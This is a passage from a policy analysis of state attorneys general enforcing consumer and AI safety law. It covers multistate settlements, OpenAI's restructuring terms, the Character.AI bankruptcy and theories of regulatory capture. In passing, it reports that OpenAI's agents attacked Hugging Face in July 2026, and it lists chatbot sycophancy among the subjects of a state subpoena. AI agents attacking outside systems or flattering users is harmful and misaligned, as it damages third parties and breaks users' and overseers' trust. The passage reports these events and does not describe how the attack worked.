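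The states' best result came in the case against Live Nation. The Justice Department and six Republican-led states accepted a $280 million settlement. The remaining states, some of them also led by Republicans, took the case to a federal jury, which found in April that the company had operated as a monopoly. The court will now consider financial penalties and could break up the company. If antitrust law had contained a freeze like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, the Justice Department's settlement might have ended the states' case too.

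In every case that states took over, federal lawyers had already investigated the company and filed a public complaint setting out the allegations. In the Live Nation case, the trial was already in progress. Taking over such a case is much less work than finding one. Nobody can list the investigations the Bureau would have opened since 2025 if it had kept its staff, so nobody knows how many the states have missed. An AI regulator that had never built any cases would leave the states much less to take over.

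The Block settlement is limited evidence that states make up for lax federal enforcement, because it followed a federal case. In 2026, 46 states won $45 million from the company, which owns the payment service Cash App, over claims that it misled customers about safety and failed to protect them from fraud. Block did not admit wrongdoing. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told States Newsroom that the states pursued the case because of lax oversight by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But under President Biden, the Bureau had already ordered Block to pay $175 million, about four times as much, for failing to protect its users.

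In other areas, states have started making inquiries that the Bureau no longer makes. The Trump administration reversed the Bureau's rules on "buy now, pay later" loans. Seven attorneys general then wrote to the six largest providers to ask about their fees, products and handling of disputes, according to Hudson Cook's *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising in Consumer Finance*.

### The fight over section 1042

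While it was dropping cases, the Bureau also tried to narrow the states' power to bring their own. Dodd-Frank bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance, and a separate clause bars finance companies from violating any of eighteen other federal laws. One of these is the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of a loan. In 2022 the Bureau had reasoned that a lender that breaks the Truth in Lending Act also breaks Dodd-Frank, so a state could sue it under section 1042.

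The Bureau withdrew that interpretation in May 2025 and has since maintained that states may enforce Dodd-Frank's own ban but not the other laws, according to Cooley's *Trump CFPB Asserts Narrower Role for State Enforcement of Federal Consumer Law* (2025). A lawyer quoted in American Banker's *CFPB seeks to block states from enforcing federal laws* took this to mean that attorneys general should "stick to their own state laws".

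By Chopra and Frotman's count, thirteen of the fifty state actions relied only on the eighteen other laws, and thirteen more combined them with the general ban. If judges adopted the Bureau's new view, states could no longer bring those 26 cases in the same form.

The law firm Covington, in *Even as States Step Up, They Can't Fully Fill CFPB's Shoes* (2025), considers the narrower interpretation the most natural and thinks that limits on the Bureau's own authority, such as the exclusion of car dealers' loans, should also bind the states. But a federal judge in Pennsylvania had ruled in January 2024 that states can enforce the other laws through section 1042. Neither of the Bureau's interpretations binds the courts.

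On January 16, 2026, Virginia's Republican attorney general, Jason Miyares, sued several companies that finance home solar panels over $200 million in loans that he called "money-losing". According to Hudson Cook, the complaint relies on both Dodd-Frank and the Truth in Lending Act, although the Bureau had announced eight months earlier that states couldn't use the second. The suit puts that question to a court. Virginia was one of the nine least active states in 2014, so a state's record can change with its attorney general or circumstances.

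States that lose a federal power can still use their own statutes, but those have gaps. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven states exempt most lenders and creditors from their UDAP laws, and 21 exempt insurance companies. It attributes the weakening of many of these laws partly to industry lobbying. In January 2025, shortly before its leadership changed, the CFPB urged states to update their statutes and, among other changes, to stop requiring proof that consumers lost money (*Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections*, 2025). That requirement could matter a great deal for AI safety, because customers usually lose no money from a skipped test unless the model later causes harm.

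The attorneys general don't think they can replace the Bureau. In December 2025, 22 of them, all Democrats, sued its acting director for cutting off resources that federal law guarantees to the states (Kelley Drye's *22 State AGs Sue CFPB Acting Director*). They object to his decision not to request money from the Federal Reserve, which funds the Bureau, unless the Fed is "profitable". In January they asked the judge to rule for them on part of the case without a trial, according to Orrick's *State attorneys general move for partial summary judgment against CFPB and Fed* (2026). Their offices are spending money to keep the Bureau funded when they could have spent it on enforcement.

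A state power to enforce federal AI rules would probably work in much the same way. If the federal regulator withdrew, a handful of states would use the power, very likely including New York. They would save some of the cases already under way and start a few new ones. They would not have the regulator's staff, complaint files or inspections, and might spend their first year arguing with the regulator about what they were allowed to enforce.

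### What a count of cases leaves out

None of these figures measures how well companies obey the law. A state might have no cases because its companies comply, its enforcement office is too small to sue, it usually leaves the subject to the federal government, or it prefers to use its own statute.

The evidence is strongest for the last explanation. States resolved 671 UDAP cases on their own in one year, compared with about fifty under section 1042 in more than a decade. The comparison isn't quite fair, because UDAP laws cover most of the economy and section 1042 covers only consumer finance. The surge of state activity after 2025 suggests that deference to federal agencies also plays a part. The size of the office seems to matter less than expected, given what Vermont and California did in 2014. It is unknown whether companies comply more in states that bring few cases.

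Case counts also give a trivial settlement the same weight as a landmark judgment. Cox and colleagues describe the work of James Park, a law professor who studied securities regulation and argues that the quality of enforcement matters more than the quantity. An enforcer can add to its count by bringing a case for breach of a broad principle, then accept a penalty so small that the company treats it as an administrative cost and changes nothing.

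A power that nobody uses can still deter a company that believes a state might use it. We therefore can't tell from the number of lawsuits whether companies obeyed the rules out of fear or never thought about them.

A better study would measure compliance directly, through inspections carried out whether or not anyone sues. Health privacy would be a good subject because clinics are numerous and mostly local, and states differ in how actively they enforce the rules. Auditors would check a random sample of clinics in two groups of states, then return a few years later, after the attorneys general in one group had opened privacy units. If compliance improved more in that group, the extra improvement would be an estimate of the effect of state enforcement.

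Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of clinics comply in both groups at the start. Later, 75% comply in the states with new privacy units and 66% in the others. Compliance rose 15 points in the first group and 6 in the second, so the estimated effect is 9 points. If auditors checked 200 clinics per group in each round, the margin of error would be about 13 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. With 800 per group in each round, the margin would be about 6.5 points, small enough to detect the effect, but this would take 3,200 audits. By comparison, the federal health department audited 115 organizations in its first round, in 2011 and 2012, and 207 in its second.

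Even 3,200 audits might be too few, because clinics in the same state have the same attorney general and tend to change together. The states that open privacy units may also differ from the others in ways that affect compliance. A federal grant for new units in states chosen by lottery would solve the second problem, though Congress seems very unlikely to agree to it.

This design wouldn't work for frontier AI, because no group of developers operates only in the inactive states. Researchers could instead track over time how quickly each developer reports incidents, whether it publishes changes to its safety framework within 30 days, and how often outside auditors find that it has broken its own promises. The independent audits that Illinois will require should supply some of this information even if no one sues.

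The Illinois and New York laws take effect on January 1. Unless someone thoroughly checks developers' compliance before then, it will be hard to tell whether the new enforcers made any difference, and even harder to separate the effect of the audits from the effect of the extra attorney general.

### Technical staff in state offices

State offices have been hiring specialists, mostly in privacy. New data privacy units were a topic at the attorneys general's consumer protection conference in autumn 2025, according to Mondaq. States Newsroom reports that attorneys general of both parties have hired former Bureau employees and that some offices have developed specialties, such as data breaches in Indiana and Illinois. New York has recruited former federal agency staff, according to Steptoe's *State Oversight*. In June 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a privacy team that he expected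 to become the largest in any state.

The staff of state attorneys general are mainly lawyers and investigators. There seems to be no national figure for how many engineers or data scientists attorneys general employ, or how many of their offices have an AI unit. This is a serious gap, since both sides of the debate make confident claims about whether states can enforce AI safety rules.

The technical skill a state needs depends on what it is trying to prove. To prove that a developer reported an incident late, it needs the dates on which the developer learned of the incident and filed the report, and any competent litigator can handle that once the documents arrive. To prove that a developer broke a safety promise, it needs internal test logs and someone who can interpret them. Proving that releasing a model was "unfair" is much harder, because the unfairness test requires weighing the harm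 against the benefits.

Gillis and colleagues tried to make that test measurable. They simulated a lender that makes credit decisions by algorithm and asked when its treatment of different groups would count as unfair. They found that existing guidance does not settle basic points, including what counts as a substantial injury and how to weigh a lender's benefits against the harm. Lending has decades of case law and plenty of data on who repays. Nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model would help someone build a weapon, so a state that brought this kind of claim would face a long dispute between experts.

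States can borrow expertise from federal agencies. In comments to the FTC on federal-state cooperation, state attorneys general said the states had relied on an FTC expert witness in a long-running case over illegal telemarketing calls by Dish Network. The federal health department trained state lawyers in health privacy enforcement in 2011, soon after Congress gave states the power to sue. A federal AI regulator could do both cheaply. But if the regulator became hostile to state enforcement, the states would lose this help when they needed it most.

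Hiring private law firms avoids that dependence. Texas did so for its biometric privacy case against Meta, which paid $1.4 billion in 2024. But cases handled this way may be less likely to restrict a company's conduct. In the 2014 data, five states, three of which relied mainly on outside lawyers, brought 19 cases that accounted for 23% of all the money that single states recovered. Of the ten cases that outside lawyers handled and two similar ones, only three ended with an order or agreement that restricted the company's conduct, compared with about 96% of state cases overall.

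That trade might be acceptable when a drug company has overcharged a state. It would be a bad one in an AI safety case, because the public gains much more from a change in how a developer tests its models than from a payment to the state. An attorney general who hired a private firm for such a case would need to settle on the safety measures before negotiations over money began.

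## Do joint state settlements produce one set of terms or many?

The 2014 cases suggest that few states act alone against a company as large as a frontier developer. If AI enforcement follows the same pattern, a developer will mostly negotiate with a coalition, and the number of different demands it faces will depend on how closely the members keep to the same terms.

### How a multistate action runs

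A multistate action usually begins with one or two offices that have received complaints or read a worrying news story. Their lawyers ask colleagues in other states, many of whom they know through the National Association of Attorneys General, whether they are interested. States that want to take part sign a confidentiality agreement so they can share evidence and drafts.

The states in a joint case form an executive committee, often of five to fifteen offices, and one or more of its members take the lead. No statute sets out how to choose them. Offices volunteer, and those with staff and experience tend to end up in charge.

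An attorney general can't issue a subpoena on another state's behalf, so either several states send a company nearly identical subpoenas, or one state sends a subpoena and the company agrees to let the others see its answers. Companies usually agree because they would otherwise have to answer the same questions many times. In return, the states often ask for a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for suing while the two sides talk.

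The lead states negotiate a single draft with the company. A settlement binds only the states that sign it, so the company wants as many states as possible to sign. In the $26 billion opioid settlement that Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors finalized in 2022, the companies paid more as more states and local governments joined.

The committee sends the final terms to the other states with a deadline, and each attorney general decides whether to sign. An attorney general who refuses must sue alone or drop the matter.

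Each state typically files its own complaint and proposed consent decree in its own court, often on the same day. The conduct terms are usually almost identical, but the payment, the state law cited and the judge differ. A forty-state settlement is therefore forty settlements with common terms, and if the company breaks a common term, any of the forty states can go back to its own judge.

### National policy without a legislature

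Terms agreed in this way can work like a national regulation. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, argues in his book *Federalism on Trial* (2015) that attorneys general have used coordinated lawsuits to make national policy, for example on how drug companies price and market their products. In his account, this litigation has mostly expanded national regulation, which doesn't fit the idea of states defending their independence from Washington. A settlement may give a company the single rule it wants, but a few state officials will have negotiated that rule privately with the company.

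Law professor Elysa Dishman sees multistate actions as a way to coordinate states that might otherwise bring follow-on actions one at a time, though this helps only with the states that join. Her article *Class Action Squared* (2020) compares these coalitions to class actions, with the lead states as the lawyers and the passive states as the class members who never meet them. A lead attorney general who wants a quick announcement can settle on terms that suit other states badly, and the passive states may have done too little work on the case to notice.

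Some states join multistate cases far more often than others. *An Examination of Multistate Antitrust Enforcement by U.S. State Attorneys General*, published in the Journal of Applied Economics & Policy, attributes this in antitrust mainly to politics, including voters' preferences and the influence of special interests, and to legal changes that made it cheaper to take part. Both give a company reason to be cautious about treating a coalition as permanent. An attorney general may leave if taking part becomes expensive or unpopular, or may lose the next election to someone who would not have joined.

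### Tobacco, 1998

Mississippi sued the big cigarette companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general agreed on a national plan worth $368.5 billion, but it needed an act of Congress, and the Senate abandoned the bill a year later. Meanwhile, four states settled individually. In November 1998 the other 46 signed one contract with the four largest manufacturers, the Master Settlement Agreement.

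| Who settled | When | Sum announced, over about 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | July 1997 | $3.4 billion |
| Florida | August 1997 | $11.3 billion |
| Texas | January 1998 | $15.3 billion |
| Minnesota | May 1998 | $6.1 billion |
| The other 46 states | November 1998 | $206 billion |

The five separate tobacco settlements had compatible terms. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had each negotiated the right to match better terms that a later state obtained, and they collected more money after Minnesota settled. By the end of 1998, all five settlements restricted billboards and other advertising that reached children.

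The 46-state tobacco agreement was the most detailed. It banned cartoon characters in cigarette advertising, outdoor and transit advertising, clothing with cigarette brand names and paid placement in films. No state refused to join. The money was divided less evenly because the agreement based each state's share mainly on smoking-related health costs. New York and California were each allotted about $25 billion, although California had far more people.

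Congress never approved the contract, though the Constitution requires its consent to some agreements between states. A small cigarette maker that hadn't signed the contract challenged it on this ground, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2002. The states therefore obtained by contract part of what the Senate had declined to enact, which is the kind of policymaking Nolette describes.

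The states could spend the money as they liked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that from 2000 to 2005 the states put about 30% of it into health care, 23% into covering budget shortfalls, and less than 4% into tobacco control.

The companies changed their conduct where the terms were specific, for example by taking down their billboards. They also raised the price of a pack by about 45 cents as soon as the states had signed, so smokers paid much of the bill, and higher prices discourage smoking. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, though taxes and anti-smoking campaigns also contributed. The companies more than doubled their marketing spending, from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, and most of the increase paid for discounts, which the agreement did not restrict. An AI developer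 that promised particular tests in a settlement could likewise keep that promise and take risks that the settlement did not cover.

Individual states went on enforcing the common terms. California sued R.J. Reynolds for advertising in magazines with many teenage readers, and in 2002 a judge ordered the company to pay $20 million. It later settled for about $17 million. Teenagers in other states presumably benefited too, since the magazines were national.

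States bound by the same wording could still get different results, however. The agreement lets the manufacturers pay a state less when they lose sales to companies outside the deal, unless the state has "diligently" enforced a law that makes those companies set money aside. For 2003 alone, fifteen states went to arbitration over their enforcement, and in 2013 the arbitrators found that nine had been diligent and six had not.

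### Mortgages, 2012

In the autumn of 2010, journalists and lawyers found that bank employees had been signing thousands of foreclosure documents without checking them, a practice known as robo-signing. The attorneys general of all fifty states opened a joint investigation led by Iowa's Tom Miller, and federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the housing department, joined the negotiations.

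The coalition nearly broke up in 2011. In August the committee removed New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, who objected that the deal would release the banks from too many other claims. California's Kamala Harris left the talks the next month because the banks were offering too little. Both states came back. The settlement, announced in February 2012, included a separate guarantee of at least $12 billion in relief for California homeowners. Schneiderman and other critics kept the release narrower than the banks wanted, so states could still sue over the packaging of bad mortgages into securities.

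Oklahoma was the only state that refused to join. Its attorney general, Scott Pruitt, thought the other states were trying to remake the mortgage industry rather than correct specific misconduct, and he settled separately with the same five banks for $18.6 million.

The five banks agreed to provide about $25 billion, of which some $20 billion was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed, and about $5 billion was cash. They also accepted some 300 standards for handling mortgages. For example, they had to give each struggling borrower a single point of contact, and they could no longer foreclose on people while considering their requests for easier terms.

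These standards had more uniform oversight than the tobacco terms. The parties filed the settlement in a single federal court in Washington, D.C., and one monitor, a former North Carolina banking commissioner, checked compliance for everyone. In 2013 he reported that four of the five banks had failed a total of eight tests. He later added tests to deal with complaints that the original ones missed. The standards expired after three and a half years, but by then the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had written similar requirements into rules for most of the industry.

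States again diverted settlement money to other uses. About $2.5 billion of the cash went to state governments, which had broadly promised to use it for housing and fraud prevention. Enterprise Community Partners, a housing nonprofit, calculated in 2012 that states had moved close to $1 billion of it into their general budgets. California took hundreds of millions, and its courts later ordered it to return $331 million. The roughly one million foreclosed borrowers who claimed a payment got about $1,480 each.

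In a settlement with a frontier developer, the single court and monitor are probably the features most worth copying. A single court keeps forty judges from interpreting the same safety promise differently, and a single monitor gives states without their own AI specialists findings they can rely on. However, the federal government's participation made this arrangement possible, and the current administration has shown little interest in suing AI developers alongside the states.

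### OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

Two attorneys general used charity law to obtain the most detailed safety terms that states have so far secured from an AI developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that the nonprofit would no longer control. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds assets, both had the power to object.

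Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, meaning all of humanity. Her office hired outside counsel and a financial adviser and coordinated with the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both states allowed the recapitalization on conditions, and Bonta set out California's conditions in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025).

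In the table, a dash marks a point that Delaware's announcement doesn't mention.

| Subject | Delaware, as announced | California's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | The same, while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The same |
| Halting a model's release | Nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee may do so, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds | The same |
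| Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board | At least two within a year, including the committee's chair | The chair and at least one other "current" director within a year |
| Notice to the attorney general | Before significant changes in corporate governance | 21 days before listed changes, such as a change of control |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general's office | — | Senior executives available quarterly, nonprofit directors twice a year |
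| Headquarters | — | In California, with 21 days' notice before a move |
| Court for disputes | — | San Francisco Superior Court |

The two sets of terms match on safety. If the committee holds back a model, it is held back everywhere, so two states obtained a safeguard that covers users in all fifty. The headquarters clause is closer to what Posner fears, because an official used power over a national company to keep jobs in the official's own state. But the clause places little burden on other states, and a requirement that OpenAI train its models in a particular way would have been a much larger imposition.

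The Delaware and California terms differ slightly even on the requirement for a second separate director. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, counts his appointment as meeting that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. He clearly satisfies Delaware's version. California's says "current" director, which could be read narrowly to mean someone who was on the board in October 2025. That would be an odd basis for a lawsuit, but a company risks such arguments when two states write down the same promise separately.

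Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) and calls the outcome a substantial improvement. It also identifies gaps, noting that the full scope of the committee's powers apparently rests on an unpublished document from September 2024 and that the two boards have almost entirely the same members.

It is hard to judge whether the terms made OpenAI safer. They were in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes that decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers raised during internal testing. Those concerns could have stopped the release without any committee. The agreement also didn't protect OpenAI from later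 investigations. California had expressly reserved its rights in other matters and sued in November. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served a subpoena.

### The coalition subpoena of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. It covered advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, its treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them). Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) lists most of these topics. A company should prefer one subpoena to many, but OpenAI's investors, who were expecting a stock market listing, couldn't tell how many states were behind this one. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm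 as IPO looms* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a dozen attorneys general had been asked for details and none had replied.

Florida was already suing OpenAI on its own. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had filed the suit at the start of June, alleging that ChatGPT was an unsafe product that had helped people commit violent crimes. In late September, Wheatley reports, he asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was cooperating with state officials and had already paused training of its most capable models.

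Florida's case shows how a state outside a coalition could disrupt its settlement. Suppose the New York coalition settled with OpenAI and required it to replace a sycophantic model within 90 days, while a Florida judge forbade new models until an outside reviewer had approved the safeguards. If the review took six months, OpenAI couldn't obey both orders and would have to ask one of the courts to change its order.

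### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. It planned to sell its platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition that grew to 41 states and the District of Columbia objected.

Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names the members. Alabama, Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, Texas and Wyoming did not join. Three of those nine have Democratic attorneys general, so party doesn't explain who stayed out. Florida and Kentucky both joined. Kentucky had already sued Character.AI on its own, so a state that acts alone against one AI company can still join other states against another.

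The coalition made uniform demands, but the court was slow to accept them. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. The judge indicated that he would overrule their objections to the bidding rules, and the company's standard sale contract, filed on November 5, included none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

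On November 20 the states objected again, this time to the lead bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was one day old when Character.AI chose it. They asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and AI models trained on it, from the sale (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). They also wanted the judge to reject the bidder and its $350,000 breakup fee, which it would have collected if another buyer had won (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge approved the company as lead bidder after learning that its backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

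The states got some of what they wanted. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The buyer will get about 19 million other accounts and the AI models. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no binding limit on how it may use the chats. The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

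The coalition was only partly responsible for the exclusion of minors, because the ombudsman and the federal bankruptcy watchdog also pushed for it, and a good deal of bad publicity added to the pressure. Much of the coordination also came from the bankruptcy itself, since every state had to object to the sale before the same judge. No such court would bring the states together in a case against a solvent developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

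### When a coalition splits

Joint action reduces fifty possible demands to a few. When 33 states jointly sued Meta in 2023, nine other attorneys general sued the same day in their own courts, so the company faced about ten new cases instead of a possible 42. That greatly reduces the paperwork, but two of the judges could still order incompatible changes to the same product.

Splits along party lines are harder to fix than a lone holdout, because each side can be large enough to block the other's settlement. In 2019 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, offered the states a deal over its role in the opioid crisis. About half of them accepted, mostly those with Republican attorneys general, and most Democrats refused. In 2022 the last holdouts, eight states and the District of Columbia, got the Sackler family, who own the company, to raise their contribution from about $4.3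 billion to as much as $6 billion. After the Supreme Court threw out the plan in 2024, every eligible state joined a new one worth $7.4 billion. The negotiations produced one set of terms and more money for the public, but they took almost six years.

The two groups of attorneys general that responded to the attack by OpenAI's agents, one Republican and one mostly Democratic, have so far made compatible requests. Their settlement terms might conflict, particularly if one group wanted to slow a developer down and the other wanted it to keep its lead over Chinese rivals.

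A developer can partly protect itself by offering early signatories the right to match later terms, as the tobacco companies did. This works only if the later terms add to the earlier ones and don't contradict them. The developer can also ask the states to file in one court and accept one monitor. Neither approach helps much in an emergency. The mortgage settlement took about sixteen months to negotiate, which was quick for a case of its size. A state that needed to stop a dangerous model within days would have to ask its own judge for an order, and the other states would have to follow later.

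## Are several enforcers harder to capture?

An attorney general can also settle cheaply, or never open a case, because a company has won the office over. Supporters of overlapping enforcement think several offices make this less likely, since the company would have to win over all of them. Economic theory supports this argument only for some ways of dividing the work.

### The theory of divided regulators

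Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several officials can protect the public even if all the officials are self-interested. They start from the fact that a regulator learns things about a company that the legislature can't see. The company may offer the regulator something to keep quiet, such as a bribe, a donation or a future job. To keep the regulator honest, the legislature has to make reporting worth at least as much as silence.

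A regulator who knows everything about a company also knows what silence is worth to it, and can demand a bribe to match. As an invented example, suppose a developer has broken two rules. Hiding both breaches would save it $10 million, but hiding one after the other has come out would save only $2 million, because investigators would already be at work. An official who has found both breaches can ask for almost $10 million. If two officials have each found one breach, and neither knows what the other will do, each must ask for less than $2 million to be sure the developer will pay. To get honest reports, the legislature would need to offer the two officials about $4 million in total, compared with $10 million for the single official.

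The saving depends on officials avoiding risk. An official who bet that the other would stay silent might ask for $8 million, so Laffont and Martimort limit their result to offers the company would accept whatever its circumstances. The officials also need different information, which AI enforcers mostly wouldn't have, since they would rely on much the same incident reports.

Dividing regulators also has a drawback. In the companion paper *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that a company facing two regulators profits less from its private information than it would with one, but that the outcome is also less efficient.

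A simpler argument for several enforcers doesn't depend on what each official knows. If any office can sue alone, a company gains little by winning over one of them. Critics reply that a company may need to win over only the most lenient office, which is true if that office's approval binds the others. Suppose each of four offices has a 20% chance of capture, independently of the rest. The chance that no office is free to sue is then 0.16% if each can sue alone, but about 59% if one captured office's approval binds the others.

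| Arrangement | Whom the company must win over | Chance that it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | That enforcer | 20% |
| Four enforcers, and one office's approval binds all | Any one of the four | 59% |
| Four enforcers, and any of them can sue alone | All four | 0.2% |

The same four officials are therefore either much worse or much better than a single enforcer, depending on the legal effect of one office's decision. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each office is captured independently. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a single donor or political movement wins over every office at once, the company's chance of escape can't fall below 10%, however many offices there are.

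### What happened when bank supervisors took turns

The best evidence on how two levels of government apply the same rules comes from banking. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have usually taken turns examining the bank, every 12 or 18 months, to cut paperwork. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

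Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The supervisors took turns examining each bank on a fixed schedule, regardless of its condition, so a steady gap between their ratings must have come from the supervisors. The rotation included only banks rated 1 or 2.

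| Rating changes | Federal supervisors | State supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades of banks that alternated between the Federal Reserve and a state | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades of banks that alternated between the FDIC and a state | 60% | 40% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the management rating, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. State examiners also reversed some of the federal downgrades, so banks' ratings on average worsened after federal examinations and improved after state ones.

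When it was the federal supervisors' turn, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits than under state supervisors, but they didn't slow their lending. These changes were fairly small. Some banks began to adjust their books about six months before the federal examiners arrived.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the states' leniency, which they called control, confusion and corruption. Control, the idea that state officials want to protect the local economy, had the most support. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. Confusion means a lack of money or skill. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard, but the number of examiners per bank made no difference.

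They found no support for corruption as an explanation. Measures of corruption in a state didn't predict how lenient its supervisors were. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter, though one would expect them to be more lenient if examiners were trying to please future employers. State supervisors were especially lenient with larger banks, but any of the three explanations could account for that, since large banks pay higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand.

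In the January 2012 version, Agarwal and colleagues named capture by the industry as a partial explanation. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), called the suggestion "insulting" and said there was no evidence for it. It also objected that state and federal examiners often work together and that a harsher rating isn't always a better one.

Cooperation between examiners would tend to narrow the measured gap, so it doesn't explain the result. The objection about harshness is stronger. Banks with a wider gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to become "problem banks" later, but regulators define a problem bank by its rating, so strict federal examiners alone could have produced that pattern. Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures in states with lenient supervisors. That finding avoids this flaw, but a weak local economy could cause both the failures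 and the leniency.

They also studied what happened when the two supervisors, who had both overseen state banks all the time, began taking turns. Over the next two years, state banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks and thrifts, and the state banks reported fewer bad loans. Supervision had become softer even though the same two supervisors were involved, so the damage seems to have come from the strict supervisor's absence every other turn.

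### Why a power to sue is different

A bank has one current rating, so a state regulator's upgrade replaces a federal regulator's downgrade. State lawsuits against an AI developer are separate, so if Ohio's attorney general declines to sue, the developer faces one fewer case but California's claim is just as strong as before. The developer also can't time its good behavior around a lawsuit as a bank can around an examination.

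Banks can change supervisors too. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks opened in states with lenient supervisors. They also cite Countrywide, a mortgage lender that moved to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 while its previous federal regulators were examining its property appraisals and riskier loans more closely. But an AI developer can't escape a state attorney general by moving its headquarters, because the state frontier laws cover developers whose models have users in the state.

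Some AI rules are closer to the banking arrangement. New York and Illinois let companies follow designated federal reporting rules instead of the state's, much as banks can choose a charter, though the federal rules can't be weaker. The freeze in the July FRONTIER Act would have gone further, because a captured U.S. Attorney General could probably have ended the states' claims with a weak settlement.

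### Donors, lobbyists and outside lawyers

In 2014, the New York Times reporter Eric Lipton described how the law firm Dickstein Shapiro had courted Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, with dinners and campaign contributions. When one of the firm's lawyers raised an investigation of her client, the maker of 5-Hour Energy drinks, Koster said he hadn't known about it. By the end of the weekend he had ordered his staff to withdraw from it. Washington, Oregon and Vermont sued the company anyway, and in 2017 a Washington judge ordered it to pay about $4.3 million.

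*The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General* (Wiedemann 2022) describes a similar example from Florida. In September 2013 Pam Bondi, then Florida's attorney general, announced that her office was considering joining New York's lawsuit against Trump University. Four days later, her political committee received $25,000 from Donald Trump's foundation. About a month after the announcement, her office decided not to act. Nobody has established that the donation caused the decision. New York continued its lawsuit, and Trump settled that case and two private ones for $25 million in 2016. Bondi became U.S. Attorney General in 2025.

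Both times another state kept going, as supporters of having several enforcers would hope. But reporters learn about an abandoned case more easily when someone else pursues it, so we can't infer from these stories how often every state gives up.

To estimate the effect of donations, Wiedemann compared companies that gave to the narrow winners of attorney general elections between 1990 and 2018 with companies that gave to the narrow losers. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. In his preferred estimate, backing the winner reduced a company's chance of investigation over the next four years by 6 to 7 percentage points, from 8 or 9 percent. Among companies that were penalized, those that had backed a winner paid between a third and half as much as the others.

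These effects are implausibly large and come from very few cases. In races decided by less than five points, states investigated 53 of 662 companies and penalized 36. Several versions of the estimate were not statistically significant, and across all races Wiedemann found no relationship between donations and investigations. Among the penalized companies, those that went on to back a winner had paid higher fines before the election, so the groups weren't as alike as the method requires. The result for investment was firmer, with companies that backed a narrow winner increasing their investment rate by 4 to 7 points more, perhaps because their managers expected less legal trouble.

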